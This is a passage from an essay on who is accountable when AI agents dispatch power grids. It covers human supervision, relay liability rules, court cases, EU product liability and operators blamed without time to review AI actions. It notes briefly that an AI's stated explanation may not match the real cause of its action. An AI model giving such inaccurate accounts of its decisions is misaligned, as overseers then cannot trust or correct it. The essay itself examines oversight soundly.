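The industry's forecast that AI will assist while people decide does not bind grid companies. The climate scientist Chen Deliang told 经济参考报 that dispatch concerns public safety, so an AI must show why it chose a plan, where the risks lie and which factors were decisive. The newspaper also reported that an energy executive at a power-system forum in Haikou in November called for clear authorisation, human supervision and accountability in daily procedures as companies come to depend on algorithms. Companies that did this would have to record who authorised an agent like Xinchang's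 and for which actions.

### The argument that only people can be accountable

Marot and colleagues, who worked at RTE, rejected a fully autonomous grid in 2020 for reasons that do not depend on error rates. They argued that a system this large and critical needs coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation, which only people could reasonably provide "today". An AI assistant might take over some tasks, but operators would remain responsible for the system, and the design would have to make clear who was in charge.

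Several operators act on the same grid at once and have to agree on who does what, and someone has to explain their decisions to neighbours and regulators. Coordination and explanation are abilities, so better technology can weaken this part of the argument. Marot and colleagues considered the AI of 2020 to be advanced pattern recognition that could not reason about causes. Language-model agents can now exchange messages, cite a procedure and simulate what would have happened otherwise, but there is still little evidence that they do so reliably during a shift. An AI's explanation also may not match the real cause of its action.

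However capable an AI is, it cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so a person or an organisation has to answer for it. This does not have to be the operator on shift. The conclusion that operators must keep control depends on a further premise, that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control. This premise is convincing for individuals but less so for companies, which already answer for many events that no employee decided on at the time.

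Protection relays act without anyone's approval, but their owner is accountable for their settings, maintenance and mistakes. Under NERC's standard PRC-004, the owner generally has 120 days after a breaker operates to determine whether its protection system worked incorrectly. If it did, the owner must correct the cause or explain why it will not. A grid company could investigate an AI's actions in the same way.

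The comparison between AI and relays fails when investigators have to decide what counts as a mistake. If a relay set to trip at 150% of a line's rating trips at 120%, investigators can prove the error from the written setting. If an AI chooses redispatch where an operator would have switched on a third line, there is no such setting to check, and both choices may be defensible. After the Iberian blackout, investigators could identify at least ten disconnections that broke the rules, because the rules specified what voltage a plant had to withstand.

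A relay also has a narrow task, protecting a particular piece of equipment, while an AI with an operator's powers could choose which district loses power. A company can answer for that choice afterwards, but customers may reasonably expect a person to have set the priorities beforehand. The comparison with relays therefore supports automatic operation for an AI with written limits and a small set of actions, such as one that keeps voltage within a band, but gives little support for an AI with general authority over a region.

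### Who pays when an AI is wrong

Suppose an employee enters too high a limit for the city's third line in the grid model. The automatic check uses the same model, so it lets the AI switch the line on, and the line later overloads and causes a blackout. The employee, the grid company that let the AI and the check share one model, and the supplier whose AI accepted the figure without checking it all contributed. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. They argue that making suppliers disclose information does not solve it, because responsibility remains divided.

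The grid company is the most obvious party for people to sue when they suffer damage. After the New York blackout of 1977, a grocer sued Con Edison over spoiled food and lost business. In *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), the state's highest court upheld a jury's finding of gross negligence, which requires much more than an ordinary mistake. The evidence included the on-duty operator's failure to shed load in time, but the company paid. Replacing the operator with an AI would not by itself remove the company's liability. A similar case about an AI would probably depend on how the company had tested and limited it.

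The company may then try to recover its losses from the supplier, but whether it can depends largely on their contract. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person will be able to claim from the maker of a defective AI without proving negligence. The rules do not cover a factory's lost production, which is often a large part of the cost of a blackout.

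### The operator who had no time

An operator can be blamed even when the company pays. Suppose an AI warns that it will disconnect a feeder in 20 seconds, but the operator would need two minutes to check the reason. The feeder supplies a clinic whose backup generator is broken. Afterwards, the log shows that the operator on duty was warned and did not object. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it.

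Treating that silence as a decision would be unfair. Article 26 requires the company to give overseers competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, but nobody can oversee a system effectively without enough of it. Where the operator must approve the AI's action, a click is likewise poor evidence of agreement if the operator had too little time to review the action properly.

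A grid company could settle who is responsible for AI decisions before an accident happens. For each kind of action, it can measure in a simulator how long operators need for a proper review. If they get less time than that in practice, the company should classify the action as automatic, whatever the screen shows, and record which manager authorised it and within which limits. The log should show how long each proposal was visible and how many others were waiting. Operators would still be responsible for what they could control, such as ignoring an alarm for ten minutes or switching off a check.

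Fear of blame can also discourage operators from overruling the AI. If they must give a written reason to reject a recommendation but can approve it with a click, they will tend to approve when unsure. The pressure would be strongest in cases like the preventive load shedding in Ohio in 2022, because when such a decision works, there is no cascade to prove that it was necessary. After the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada task force recommended that operators who shed load under approved guidelines be protected from liability and retaliation. Operators who overrule an AI in good faith would need the same protection to use their authority in practice.
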